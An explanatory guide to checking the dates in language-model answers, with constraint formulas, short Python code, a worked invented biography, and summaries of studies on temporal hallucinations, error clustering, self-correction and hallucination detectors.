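Dates are easier to compare than words such as "imply". If an answer gives a person's birth date, death date and age at death, arithmetic shows whether the three are consistent. A program should do that arithmetic, because language models make mistakes with dates even when they have found the right ones. InstructGPT, for example, found the right dates but still called Atzerodt older than Johnson.

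### Running the check

1. List every date in the answer, along with the event it belongs to, its precision (day, month or year) and the words that state it. Include ages, durations and weekdays.
2. Write down the relations that must hold between them, such as birth before death.
3. Test each relation in code, with three possible results: the statements fit, they conflict, or the dates are too vague to tell.
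4. For each conflict, report every statement involved, because any of them may be the wrong one.

A model can draw up the list and write the code, but the user should compare the list with the text. *Time as Structure* (Zhyrko, Verberne and Han, 2026) shows how much the answer depends on the list. It looks at UK employment tribunals, where someone who loses a job normally has three months to bring a claim, and compares two ways of finding out whether a claim was in time. The model either read the judgment and answered directly, or only listed the dated events and left a program to work out the deadline. The 427 test cases came from seven real rulings, with the dismissal date moved a day at a time across the deadline.

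With Gemma, a small Google model, as the reader, both methods gave an answer in 286 cases. The program was right in 90.2% of them and Gemma alone in 61.2%. The program was right 98.3% of the time when Gemma had listed the right starting date, and about half the time when it hadn't. In a third of all the cases, the program gave no answer because it found either no date that matched the legal starting event or several that disagreed. If those cases count as errors, it scored slightly lower than Gemma alone, 60.4% against 64.6%. All the cases come from seven rulings, so these percentages are rough, but they suggest that most of the risk is in step 1. In a contract, one of the models counted 21 days from the date of a letter, when the clause said to count from the day the agreement came into force.

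### Useful constraints

| Constraint | Formula |
|---|---|
| Order of events | earlier event ≤ later event |
| Age | year of event − year of birth, minus 1 if the birthday is still to come that year |
| Duration | end − start = stated length |
| People alive at the same time | latest birth ≤ earliest death |
| Weekday | days since a known Monday, divided by 7: remainder 0 is Monday, 1 is Tuesday, and so on |
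| Citation | date of cited document ≤ date of citing document |
| Object in use | date the object became available ≤ date of use |

Python, a common programming language, has a calendar built in, so the age and weekday checks take a few lines:

```python
from datetime import date

def age(born, day):
    birthday_to_come = (day.month, day.day) < (born.month, born.day)
    return day.year - born.year - birthday_to_come

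age(date(1871, 3, 14), date(1934, 1, 2))   # 62
date(1871, 3, 14).strftime("%A")           # Tuesday
```

The subtraction in the function works because Python treats a true condition as 1 and a false one as 0.

Order constraints can conflict as a group even if no two of them conflict. If a model says in three separate answers that the strike came before the election, the election before the fire, and the fire before the strike, no timeline fits all three. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that asking about events two at a time tends to produce contradictions like this. Asking about every pair also takes 45 questions for ten events, while asking for each event's date and sorting the dates in code takes only ten.

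"Before" and "after" are not enough to describe how events that last for some time relate to each other. The same paper uses the 13 relations that James Allen defined in 1983, which cover every way two periods can be arranged. For example, one period can end exactly when the other starts, partly overlap it, or fall inside it. Most checks only have to test whether the periods overlap at all. George Washington (1732–1799), Thomas Jefferson (1743–1826) and Abraham Lincoln (1809–1865) were never all alive at once, because the latest birth, in 1809, came after the earliest death, in 1799. Jefferson and Lincoln did overlap, because Lincoln was born before Jefferson died in 1826.

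Under the citation rule, a document can't cite one that didn't exist yet. *TEMPO* (2026) automates a version of this rule for models asked to "predict" past events using only what people knew by a cutoff date. A Gemini model splits the prediction's reasoning into single claims, notes the date each refers to, and then checks each claim against web search results. A claim that states the event's outcome or one of its consequences always counts as a violation.

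The last constraint in the table needs the date the object became available, which the answer may not contain. *AnachroBench* (2026) shows how much that date can help. It includes 84 pairs of images, each an original and a copy with an object from the wrong period added. GPT-4o judged 10.7% of the pairs correctly, but 92.9% once the question included the object's name and the date it was invented or first widely used. Naming the object probably helped too, since it showed the model where to look. Llama-3.2-11B, a smaller model, didn't improve.

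Genealogists have used rules like these for years. On 5 July 2020, WikiTree's *DD Challenge Dates XV*, a page on which volunteers compete to fix errors in a shared family tree, listed 300 people recorded as having died before they were born, 4,263 who were "too old", and 3,955 who had died too young to be parents. No one can die before being born, so every record flagged by the first rule contains an error. The other two rules depend on where someone sets the age limit, so the records they flag need another look but may be correct.

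### An invented biography

Suppose a model writes this about a chemist:

> He was born on 14 March 1871 and entered university in 1889, aged 16. He taught from 1899 to 1921, a total of 22 years, and died on 2 January 1934, aged 63.

He died ten weeks before his 63rd birthday, so the stated age of 63 conflicts with his birth and death dates. A check that only subtracts the years, 1934 − 1871, would miss the conflict because it also gives 63.

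The text gives only the year he entered the university, 1889. He was 17 if he entered before 14 March and 18 otherwise. No day in 1889 makes him 16, so this is also a conflict. Code can test a year-only date by running the age function on 1 January and 31 December of that year.

The teaching career could have lasted "22 years", because late 1899 to early 1921 is a little over 21 years and early 1899 to late 1921 is almost 23.

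Both conflicts involve the date of birth, but correcting that date alone can't resolve them. Someone who was 63 on 2 January 1934 was born no later than 2 January 1871, and someone who was 16 at any time in 1889 was born no earlier than 2 January 1872, so no birth date fits both ages. At least two of the five statements (the birth, the death, the university year and the two ages) must therefore be wrong, and the check doesn't show which ones.

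### The same biography ten years later

Now move every date ten years later and leave the ages and the duration alone:

| Claim | Original dates | Result | Shifted dates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Died aged 63 | 14 March 1871, 2 January 1934 | 62, conflict | 14 March 1881, 2 January 1944 | 62, conflict |
| Entered university aged 16 | 14 March 1871, 1889 | 17 or 18, conflict | 14 March 1881, 1899 | 17 or 18, conflict |
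| Taught for 22 years | 1899, 1921 | 21 to 23, fits | 1909, 1931 | 21 to 23, fits |

Every result is the same. Age and duration depend only on the difference between two dates, and adding the same number to both leaves the difference unchanged:

(end + 10) − (start + 10) = end − start

The order of events doesn't change either, so if a model corrected both ages but placed the chemist's whole life in the wrong decade, the biography would pass all of these checks.

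To catch such a shift, the checker needs at least one date from outside the biography. Suppose the biography adds that he stopped teaching three years after the First World War ended. The war ended in 1918, so he would have stopped in 1921, which fits the original dates but not the shifted ones. The outside date can come from a reference work, a document the user already has, or an event so well known that the model is very unlikely to get its date wrong.

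Zhyrko and colleagues relied on the same fact when they made their test cases. They moved each dismissal together with every earlier date in the story, so that the text stayed consistent. They left the date of the claim unchanged, so only a comparison with that date could show whether the claim was now late.

A stated weekday can also be used to check a date against the calendar. If the biography says that the chemist was born on a Tuesday, 14 March 1871 passes, but 14 March 1881 fails because it was a Monday. A wrong date still has about a one-in-seven chance of falling on the stated weekday, and some shifts don't change the weekday at all. For example, moving the birth and death 28 years later, to 1899 and 1962, leaves both on a Tuesday.

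### False alarms

The most basic false alarm comes from comparing dates of different events. Dhuliawala and colleagues include one in their description of chain-of-verification. Their draft mentions "the 1845 U.S. annexation of Texas", the verification question asks when Texas seceded from Mexico, and the answer is 1836. They say the comparison step should detect an inconsistency, but both dates are right. Texas seceded from Mexico in 1836 and joined the United States in 1845. The only constraint is that the secession came before the annexation, and these dates satisfy it. Changing 1845 to 1836 would put an error into a correct draft. Listing each date with its event prevents this, because the program then compares two dates for equality only if they belong to the same event. To test the 1845 date, the question should have been "When did the United States annex Texas?"

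**Counting conventions.** A festival from 1 to 5 May lasts five days, but subtracting the dates gives four. Similarly, someone could fairly say that the chemist taught in 23 calendar years, counting both 1899 and 1921. In UK law, a period of three months "beginning with" 14 March ends on 13 June, because 14 March counts as the first day, while three months after 14 March is 14 June. Months also vary in length, so three months from 14 March is 92 days, not 90. Zhyrko and colleagues therefore keep months as months until the program applies them to a real date.

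**Year-only dates.** *PaTeCon* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2023) looks for conflicting dates in Wikidata, the database behind many of Wikipedia's fact boxes. Wikidata gives 1991 as both the start and the end of Barack Obama's job at the law firm Sidley Austin, so we can't tell from the dates how long he stayed. The paper's program treats December 2021 as earlier than 2022, but returns "unknown" for whether January 2022 came before an event dated only 2022. A program that could return only "true" or "false" would sometimes report a conflict where there is none.

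**Calendars.** George Washington was born on 11 February 1731 by the calendar of the time, but modern books give 22 February 1732. Britain and its colonies then used the Julian calendar, which was 11 days behind today's Gregorian calendar, and began the year on 25 March. Washington died on 14 December 1799, aged 67, but a program that used his old-style date of birth would calculate 68 and flag the correct age as wrong. Weekday checks can fail too. The Bolsheviks seized power in Russia on Wednesday 25 October 1917 by the Julian calendar, which is 7 November in the Gregorian calendar. Python applies the Gregorian calendar to every date, so it reports 25 October 1917 as a Thursday.

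The US government's fiscal year 2026 began on 1 October 2025. An answer that puts a payment in both November 2025 and fiscal year 2026 is therefore consistent, but a program that treats fiscal year 2026 as calendar year 2026 would flag it.

**Editions.** Suppose an answer says that an essay from 1950 cites a book from 1962. The answer may still be correct, because the book could have first appeared in 1938 and been reprinted in 1962. The citation rule needs the date of the edition that the essay's author could have read. An essay can also cite a forthcoming book.

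An invention may exist for years before people can use it. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) asked GPT-4.1 whether various US presidents could have used particular inventions while in office. The answer key left out any president whose term overlapped the years between an invention and its first recorded use in the White House. GPT-4.1 still wrongly ruled out rail travel for William Henry Harrison, who was president in 1841, when trains were already running, and photography under Zachary Taylor and Millard Fillmore, although it was practical by the 1840s. A checker should look up the earliest possible date and return "unknown" for the years between that date and ordinary use.

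A constraint that is too broad can do more damage than all of these. Chen and colleagues examined a set of hand-written rules from 2017, one of which barred anyone from belonging to two sports teams at the same time, although footballers often play for both a club and a national team. On a sample of 50,000 Wikidata facts, the rules produced 107,104 possible conflicts, 103,662 of them from that one rule. Their own program learned narrower rules from the data, such as that nobody can play for two national football teams at once, and reported 971 conflicts on the same sample. But of 50 rules it learned from a much larger part of Wikidata, the researchers judged that half were correct, 36% had obvious exceptions and 14% were wrong.

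A new rule is worth running on a few answers known to be correct before anyone trusts it, because any flag it raises there is a false alarm. WikiTree lets its volunteers record false alarms one by one, and its *DBE 102* lists "False Error" among the labels they can give a flag.

### Automated tests

*Detecting LLM Fact-conflicting Hallucinations Enhanced by Temporal-logic-based Reasoning* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents the most formal automated version of date checking. It extends *Drowzee* (Li and colleagues, 2024), a program that generates test questions from known facts, by adding *temporal logic*, a notation for statements about when things are true.

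The program takes facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata and gives events a start and end year. It then builds a random statement about one or two events, using operators such as "at some point", "throughout", "until" and "next year". Logical rules turn the statement into a list of the years in which it would be true. If the year in the question is on that list, the right answer is yes.

For an event that lasted from year *s* to year *e*, the two most useful rules are:

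- "At some point between *a* and *b* years from now" is true in the years from *s* − *b* to *e* − *a*.
- "Throughout the period from *a* to *b* years from now" is true in the years from *s* − *a* to *e* − *b*.

The Victorian era ran from 1837 to 1901. Someone in 1800 would have been right to say that it would arrive within 40 years. Here *a* is 0 and *b* is 40, so the statement is true if made between 1797 and 1901. They would have been wrong to say that the whole period from 30 to 50 years ahead would be Victorian, since that is true only if said between 1807 and 1851. Thirty years after 1800 is 1830, seven years before the era began.

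One test question was whether the cartoon *Ben 10* aired between one and three years after 2000. Claude 3.5 correctly gave the series' dates as 27 December 2005 to 15 April 2008, but then placed them between 2001 and 2003 and answered yes. A user could catch this error without checking Wikipedia, because the answer contains both sets of dates and they don't overlap.

The researchers asked nine models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama and Mistral, 1,800 such questions. Depending on the model, between 16.7% and 39.2% of the responses contained hallucinations. Faulty reasoning was a more common cause than wrong facts. Questions with "at some point", "throughout" and "until" were the hardest for the models, and plain negations were the easiest.

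These rates are hard to apply to everyday use. The models are old, and the program counted "I don't know" as a correct response. It also checked the facts in the model's explanation, so a response with a correct yes or no could still fail. The wording may also have caused errors, since the basic template for "throughout" is a question about whether an event did "globally happen" within a time frame. The events were dated only by year, although the researchers say the method could handle days.

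Because it needs the right answers in advance, the program tests a model in general and can't check a new answer whose truth nobody knows. Zhyrko and colleagues designed a test for that situation. They asked models six separate questions about each tribunal case: the date of the claim, the deadline, the last day on which the claim would have been in time, the number of days late, whether it was in time, and whether the claimant had complied with the time limit. The answers must satisfy four constraints:

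- last day in time = deadline
- days late = date of claim − deadline
- in time exactly when days late ≤ 0
- complied exactly when in time

GPT-5.4 broke at least one of the constraints in four of the seven cases. All of its violations involved the first two constraints, so its verdicts always agreed with its count of days, but its dates did not always agree with that count. When it answered all six questions in a single prompt, the contradictions disappeared, but its verdicts matched the tribunal's in four cases instead of five. The model could see its other answers, so it could make them consistent without getting them right, which is another reason to ask each question in a fresh context.

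*Temporal Referential Consistency* (2025) uses a simpler pair of questions. One asks about a fact at a given date, such as January 1994, and the other asks about the same fact but identifies the date by an event. The two answers should match, but in several languages they often didn't. Anyone who tries this has to confirm that the event happened at that date, or the comparison will repeat the Texas mistake.

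For long texts, a program can also search for the conflicting statements. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) built one for fiction written by language models. A model picks out passages likely to conflict, compares them in pairs, and reports each contradiction with both quotes and their positions. It looks for problems such as clashing dates and seasons, journeys with two different lengths, people who age at the wrong rate, and characters in two places at once.

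To test the program, the researchers had a model write 200 stories with planted errors. Of these errors, 200 concerned time or plot. The program found 120 of them and raised 27 other flags in that category, for a recall of 60% and a precision of 82%. Two professional novelists found 20% on average, with a precision of 46%. They earned a dollar a story and read all 200 stories in two days, so more careful readers would probably do better. The category also includes problems such as abandoned plot lines, so the figures don't measure date errors alone.

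The program has a language model compare the dates. For a factual answer, it makes more sense to have the model find the passages and quotes, and then have code subtract the dates.

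## What a wrong date says about the rest of the answer

The chemist's biography in the previous section failed the age check because it said he died at 63, but by its own dates he was 62. How much a reader should distrust the rest of the biography depends on what caused the error.

If a model's biography of a chemist gives the wrong age, the model may have subtracted incorrectly from two correct dates. The error then affects only the age and anything the model worked out from it. The model may instead have recalled a date imprecisely, with the right year but the wrong day. In that case the event is real, but the other exact dates in the biography need checking. Or the model may have invented a date because it had learned nothing about the event. It may then have learned just as little about the chemist's education and career, and at worst the chemist never existed.

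### Telling the causes apart

1. Recompute. Ages, durations, deadlines and weekdays follow from other dates, so code can work them out again from the model's own figures. A different result means that the model slipped or that one of the dates is wrong.
2. Ask again. Put an open question about each date to the model several times, in a fresh context and in different words each time.
3. Look it up. Find the date in a reference work, and confirm that the person or event exists.

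| When asked again, the model gives | The reference work gives | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| The same dates each time | The same dates | Slip in calculation |
| The same year but different days | The same year | Imprecise recall |
| Years that are far apart | Another date, or no such event | Invention |
| The same date each time | A different date | Persistent error |

A model repeats the same date whether it learned the date correctly or has a persistent error, so only looking the date up can tell the two apart.

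*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) sorts errors in a similar way, by whether they disappear when someone rewords the question. If any wording gets the right answer, the model already had the knowledge. The paper calls such an error a "semantic illusion", and calls an error that survives every rewording a "confabulation". Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" in nearly the opposite sense, for answers that change arbitrarily.

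Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, give an example where asking again reveals imprecise recall. The First Punic War lasted from 264 to 241 BCE. The answer to a short question was "264 to 243 BCE", and the answer within a longer text was "264 to 241 AD". Both are wrong, but together they contain every part of the right answer, which blind guessing would be unlikely to produce. They tested 16 small models on the same questions in both forms, and the models usually did better on the short ones. If a model changes a date when asked about it alone, the second answer is therefore more likely to be right, though this is only a tendency.

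Another way to recheck an answer is to reverse the question. Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025), in *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, describe a model that gave Fiorentina as the footballer Bernardo Corradi's team in 2006. When they asked when Corradi played for Fiorentina, its answer was that he never did. When they left out the year and asked which team he played for, its answer was the Italian national team. That doesn't contradict the first answer, because a footballer can play for both a club and a country.

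A test on 3,000 questions used the agreement between Llama 3.1's answers to four rewordings of each question to predict whether its first answer was right. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the prediction was 14.9% better than always making the same guess. Agreement across rewordings is therefore useful evidence, but too weak to replace looking up the answer.

### How often models slip in calculation

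Gaere and von Wangenheim (2025), in *PRIMETIME*, isolated calculation by giving models a date and asking for the date 250 days later. For example, 250 days after 15 March 2024 is 20 November 2024. The model needs to recall only the lengths of the months and the rule for leap years. Each model answered 100 questions under each of nine prompts, and its accuracy depended heavily on the prompt:

| Model | Worst prompt | Best prompt |
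|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash preview | 24% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57% | 95% |

Gemini 3 Flash got every answer right with a plain instruction but only 24% right with a prompt that included worked examples. The dates ranged from the year 1000 to 9999, so the questions were more unusual than most that users ask, but the calendar rules are the same.

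When a model failed, it typically missed by more than 100 days. These results show that you can't tell from the size of an error whether the model made a slip or invented the date.

Some models, including GPT-5, did worse when the same calculation was part of a larger question. Gaere and von Wangenheim asked whether someone who needed 250 days to prepare, starting on 2 January 2028, would be ready for an event on 27 August. The answer is no, because the dates are only 238 days apart. Random guessing would get 50% of such questions right. Claude Opus 4.5 got between 54% and 68% right without instructions to reason step by step, and all of them right with those instructions. GPT-5 improved from 60–71% to 75–86% with the same instructions, still below its scores on the plain calculation. Gemini 3 Flash preview got at least 99% right with every prompt.

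GPT-5 was much better than ordinary software at reading dates. It correctly converted between 89% and 98% of dates in formats as odd as "19:34, Tuesday 31#March#2026", while the best of six date-reading programs converted 36%. This is another reason to have the model read the dates and use code only for the arithmetic.

Two other benchmarks test harder calendar rules. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) introduces CivilTime-Bench, which covers time zones, numbered weeks and clock changes. On the night when US clocks go forward, for example, one minute after 1:59 am is 3:00 am. With a plain prompt, GPT-5-nano scored highest of the seven small models tested, at 73% to 77%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 57% to 58%, and none of the five open models scored above 41%.

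*SPAN* (Miao, Fu and Wei, 2025) tested how well models convert dates between the Gregorian calendar and five others, including the Hebrew, Islamic and Chinese lunar calendars. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and three open models averaged 34.5% accuracy. A language model that wrote and ran code, with access to a calendar converter, reached 95.31%. This is the clearest evidence that code prevents slips, although the converter also supplied calendar knowledge that the models may have lacked.

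A model with access to a tool may not use it at the right moment. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six open models tools for tasks such as large sums and finding a free slot among many meetings. By default, the models called tools even for easy tasks. A prompt that described tools as expensive made Qwen3-4B call them less on hard tasks too, where each skipped call lowered accuracy about two and a half times as much as on easy ones. Someone who wants a reliable date should therefore tell the model to run code, then check that it did.

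Putting known dates in order is a simpler task, and reasoning models can do it very well. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* used only presidents and events that the model had already dated correctly, so a wrong order couldn't come from a wrong date. GPT-4.1 ordered five twentieth-century events correctly in 45% of trials, but never ordered 20 correctly. GPT-5, set to medium or high reasoning effort, made no mistakes on lists of up to 43 US presidents. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also made no mistakes on presidents, but only when it could reason at length first.

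Those perfect scores may come partly from memory, because the presidents are a famous list that a model can memorize. GPT-4.1 came closer to the right order with all 43 presidents than with a random 20. But GPT-5 with minimal reasoning effort also failed on long lists, so the extra reasoning helped.

Newer models have replaced all of these and probably make fewer slips. The scores also measure how often a model fails when it has to calculate, not what share of the wrong dates in ordinary answers come from calculation. Li and colleagues found that faulty reasoning caused more hallucinations than wrong facts did, but they wrote their questions to require reasoning about time. In a typical biography, the model recalls most of the dates and calculates only a few ages and durations, so a slip in calculation could plausibly explain a wrong age but is unlikely to explain a wrong date of birth.

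### How precisely models recall dates

Wallat and colleagues asked six models to date major events from 1750 to 2023. GPT-4 gave the right year for 77.0% of events and the right day for 56.3%, a relative drop of 27%. The drop was larger for the other models. Llama 3.1, a small model, fell from 52.8% to 13.0%, a relative drop of 75%.

If the events were equally hard in both tests, GPT-4 got the day wrong in about a quarter of the cases where it got the year right, and Llama did so in about three-quarters. A wrong day in the right year is therefore a common error about real events and weak evidence that the model invented anything.

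A wrong year is harder to interpret. Most of Llama's wrong years were fairly close to the right one, and they tended to be too recent, but its worst guess was off by more than 300 years. The study used models that are now old, so its percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The drop in accuracy between giving the year and giving the exact day is more likely to persist, because an exact day contains more detail and many texts mention only the year.

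Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, looked for imprecise recall without asking for any dates. They gave models sets of 20 people or works and asked about each pair which came first. Answers about pairs can form a circle that fits no timeline, and the score is roughly the share of answers that someone would have to reverse to get a single one:

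| Model | Recent figures | Ancient figures |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.1% | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.1% | 13.7% |
| o4-mini | 3.7% | 14.7% |

The recent set included Michael Jackson and Steve Jobs, and the "ancient" set included medieval writers. All three models gave contradictory answers more often about the older, mostly less famous people, as expected if the models had learned those dates less precisely.

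Sometimes a model recalls a real fact but attaches it to the wrong year. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 721 multiple-choice questions about medical guidelines that had changed. Each question offered the current recommendation, an outdated one, two wrong ones and an "I don't know" option. GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time and the outdated one 15.1% of the time. When the question named the year of an older guideline, making the older recommendation the right answer, the tested models' accuracy was 25% to 54% of their accuracy on current guidelines.

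The models' answers also changed back and forth between neighbouring years without a matching change in the guidelines. Tools that let the models search medical sources changed the results by between −3.15% and +14.14%, so they did not fully solve the problem.

When the right answer to a question changes over time, a wrong date can make the rest of the answer wrong. A model may accurately recall a treatment from a 2018 guideline, but that treatment may be wrong for a patient in 2024. To catch this error, the reader needs to check that the recommendation appears in the edition for the stated year, not only that the guideline exists.

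### Whether errors come together

No known study directly tests whether answers with a wrong date contain more errors elsewhere. The closest evidence is about whether factual errors of any kind cluster within an answer.

Errors in an answer could cluster because one leads to another, as in snowballing, or because both come from the same gap in the model's knowledge. In the sentence that described Alfred Tarski as a painter born in 1924, the profession and the date were both wrong, though neither error requires the other. Either kind of clustering would make a wrong date a warning that the rest of the answer may be wrong too.

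Obaid ul Islam and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that errors cluster. They asked their 16 models 600 questions that each required five facts. A fact was right 45% of the time if the previous one was right, 30% if the previous one was wrong, and 24% if the previous three were wrong.

Part of that decline comes from position. Accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. Only the fourth and fifth facts can follow three errors in a row, and accuracy at those positions was already between about 30% and 35%. The questions also covered both the most-read and the least-read Wikipedia pages, so a run of errors may simply occur because the topic is obscure or the model is one of the weaker ones, rather than because one error caused the next.

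Zhao and colleagues found a much smaller effect in GPT-4o's biographies. They marked each fact 1 if it was wrong and 0 if it was right, and calculated how closely each mark matched the next:

r = Σ(xₜ − x̄)(xₜ₊₁ − x̄) / Σ(xₜ − x̄)²

Here xₜ is the mark for fact t and x̄ is the average mark for that biography. If a biography has ten facts and only the fourth and fifth are wrong, r is 0.35. If only the third and eighth are wrong, r is −0.28. Across all the biographies, r averaged about 0.1, and the correlation disappeared for facts further apart.

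Zhao and colleagues call this effect weak, but it matters more than it appears to because errors were rare. In a biography where 9% of facts are wrong, a correlation of 0.1 means that a fact has about an 18% chance of being wrong if the previous one was wrong, compared with 8% if the previous one was right. Some of this effect may be a single mistake counted twice, since neighbouring facts often come from the same sentence.

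They also planted errors in the biographies. In one, they changed Harrison Ford's date of birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943 and had GPT-4o write the rest. Across all the biographies, the planted errors lowered the share of correct facts in the first sentence from 97.1% to 83.0%. The share fell only from 92.0% to 91.5% in the second sentence, and it rose slightly, from 90.8% to 91.2%, over everything after the first sentence. A wrong date at the start therefore barely affected the accuracy of the rest.

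That result doesn't show that a model's own wrong date is harmless, because GPT-4o still had just as much information about Harrison Ford after the researchers changed his birthday. When a model produces a wrong date unprompted, the error may be a sign that it has little information about the person.

The correlation can't detect this either, because the formula compares each fact with the average for its own biography. In an invented example, half of a model's biographies are of famous people, with 5% of facts wrong, and half are of obscure people, with 40% wrong. Within each biography, the errors fall at random, so r is close to zero. A fact picked at random from all the biographies has a 22.5% chance of being wrong. If the reader finds a wrong date, the biography is eight times as likely to be of an obscure person as of a famous one, and the chance that another fact in it is wrong rises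 to 36%.

The increase depends on what caused the error. If the wrong date came from a calculation slip that is equally likely in both kinds of biography, it doesn't help us tell which kind this is, so the chance stays at 22.5%.

Counting the errors in each answer can show whether errors cluster in some answers, and two studies give opposite results. For *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos asked ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM questions about up to 300 documents on efforts to ban TikTok in the United States. Only 12 of the 40 answers contained hallucinations, but the paper's published averages work out to about 36 hallucinations in total. If 36 errors fell at random across 40 answers, about 24 answers would contain at least one.

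The questions probably explain much of this. ChatGPT and Gemini both hallucinated on the most specific question regardless of how many documents they had, and those answers make up five of the 12 faulty ones. The sample is also small, and one person judged all the answers.

*HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026) covers far more answers and shows no sign of clustering. It marks 2,419 errors in 4,000 Arabic answers. These errors affect 1,789 answers, close to the roughly 1,815 expected if they were scattered at random. Only 22.1% of the faulty answers contain more than one marked error. These counts may understate clustering, because one marked passage can contain several wrong details and a short answer has little room for a second error.

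Together, these studies support treating an invented date as a moderate warning about other facts on the same subject, especially those next to it, but they don't justify assuming the whole answer is false. A wrong day in the right year is a weaker warning, and a calculation error mainly affects figures that depend on it.

Correct dates offer limited reassurance. Hagar and colleagues found that the models rarely got names or numbers wrong. Most errors were unsupported interpretations, such as stating a senator's opinion as fact or claiming that an article was "written for a general audience". An answer can contain many such errors and still pass every date check.

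## How many real errors self-checks catch

The simplest self-check is to ask a model to review its own answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested whether this helps when the model gets no outside information. They had models answer a question, review the answer and then answer the question again. These are the percentages of correct answers:

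| Model and questions | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Reviewing only wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

Accuracy fell after review in all four rows. For the last column, the researchers used the answer key to stop models from revising correct answers. Earlier papers reported gains from self-correction measured this way, but a user who has the answer key doesn't need the check.

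Even the gains with the answer key are weak evidence that the models could find their own mistakes. Each common-sense question has five options. Replacing each wrong answer with a random untried option, up to twice, would fix half of the wrong answers on average and raise GPT-3.5's accuracy to about 88%, close to the 89.7% it reached with the key.

After reviewing its answers twice, GPT-3.5 still gave its first answer to about three-quarters of the maths problems. When it changed an answer, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. Repeated attempts worked better than review. A version of GPT-3.5 got 76.7% of the problems right in one attempt, and 88.2% when the researchers took the most common of nine answers. Three copies of the model that criticized each other's work got 83.0% right, also with nine responses.

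### Chemistry facts

Those models are long out of date. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, tested self-critique and chain-of-verification on Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and two open models, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B. They gave each model the same 528 prompts about compounds and crystals three times. The models had to recall facts such as a compound's molecular formula, its formation energy (the energy change when it forms from its elements) and its space group (a label for the symmetry of a crystal). A program compared the answers with public databases.

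The models did well on famous compounds and badly on obscure ones. The share of wrong formulas rose from 0% for the best-known group to 58% for the most recent. The overall error rates below leave out responses in which the program found no clear answer:

| | First answer | After self-critique | After chain-of-verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular formula | 21.7% | within 1 point | 18.8% |
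| Formation energy | 31.3% | about 38% | 29.5% |
| Space group | 5.8% | within 1 point | 6.0% |

Chain-of-verification had little effect. Polat and colleagues call the error rate for formulas essentially unchanged, although a fall of 2.9 points would mean that roughly one in eight wrong formulas disappeared. The figure for formation energy is adjusted because about a quarter of the answers after chain-of-verification used a typographic minus sign that the grading program misread, which inflated the raw error rate.

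Self-critique turned 55 correct formation energies into wrong ones and fixed only 35. Some of the 55 new errors may come from misread minus signs, which the published self-critique figures don't correct for, but there is still no evidence that self-critique helped.

Outside information helped much more. When a program checked each formula against a database and gave the model the right value after a mismatch, the share of wrong formulas fell from 22% to 4%. Given the right value, the models fixed 80% to 97% of the flagged errors, depending on the kind of fact.

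### Four ways of flagging the same answers

The chemistry experiment also compared four detectors on the models' first answers:

- **Database check:** a program looks the value up.
- **Model as judge:** an advanced reasoning model judges the answer without any tools.
- **Disagreement:** the original model answers eight more times, and the detector flags the answer if no single value makes up more than a quarter of those attempts.
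- **Semantic entropy:** the detector groups the same eight attempts by meaning and flags the answer if they spread over many groups.

The false-alarm rates here are approximations worked out from the published precision, recall and error rates:

| Detector | Formulas: recall | Formulas: precision | Formulas: false alarms | Energies: recall | Energies: precision | Energies: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
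| Database check | 92% | 51% | 24% | 31% | 55% | 12% |
| Model as judge | 71% | 86% | 3% | 53% | 53% | 21% |
| Disagreement | 85% | 40% | 35% | 67% | 36% | 54% |
| Semantic entropy | 93% | 31% | 57% | 57% | 51% | 25% |

Disagreement caught most of the wrong formulas, but it also flagged about a third of the right ones. On formation energies it was hardly better than chance, since 36% of the flagged answers were wrong, compared with about 31% of all answers.

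The judge had by far the fewest false alarms on formulas, but this is better evidence for using a second model than for self-checking. Qwen3-235B got 46% of its formulas wrong and GPT-5.5 only 1%, so a strong judge probably knew the correct versions of many formulas that the weaker models had invented.

On space groups, the judge caught 38% of the errors, disagreement 17% and semantic entropy 20%. The first answers included only 16 wrong space groups, so these figures are rough.

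The database check can also raise false alarms when it compares different quantities. It flagged 116 answers about band gaps, a property that affects how a material conducts electricity, but 107 of those answers were correct. The models had given measured values, while the database held calculated ones, which tend to be lower. The two Texas dates caused a false alarm in the same way.

#### High recall without better answers

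When the researchers built the database check into a system that corrected answers as it went, the check caught only 19% of the wrong formation energies. They then added disagreement as a second check on the answers that had passed the first. This raised the share caught to about 94%, but the final answers were no more accurate.

The second stage flagged 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's formation energies, including 94% of the correct ones. A check that flags nearly everything automatically has high recall, and its precision is just the share of answers that were wrong to begin with, here 28%. The flags also didn't provide the right value, and when the models answered the flagged questions again, only 46% of the new answers were right.

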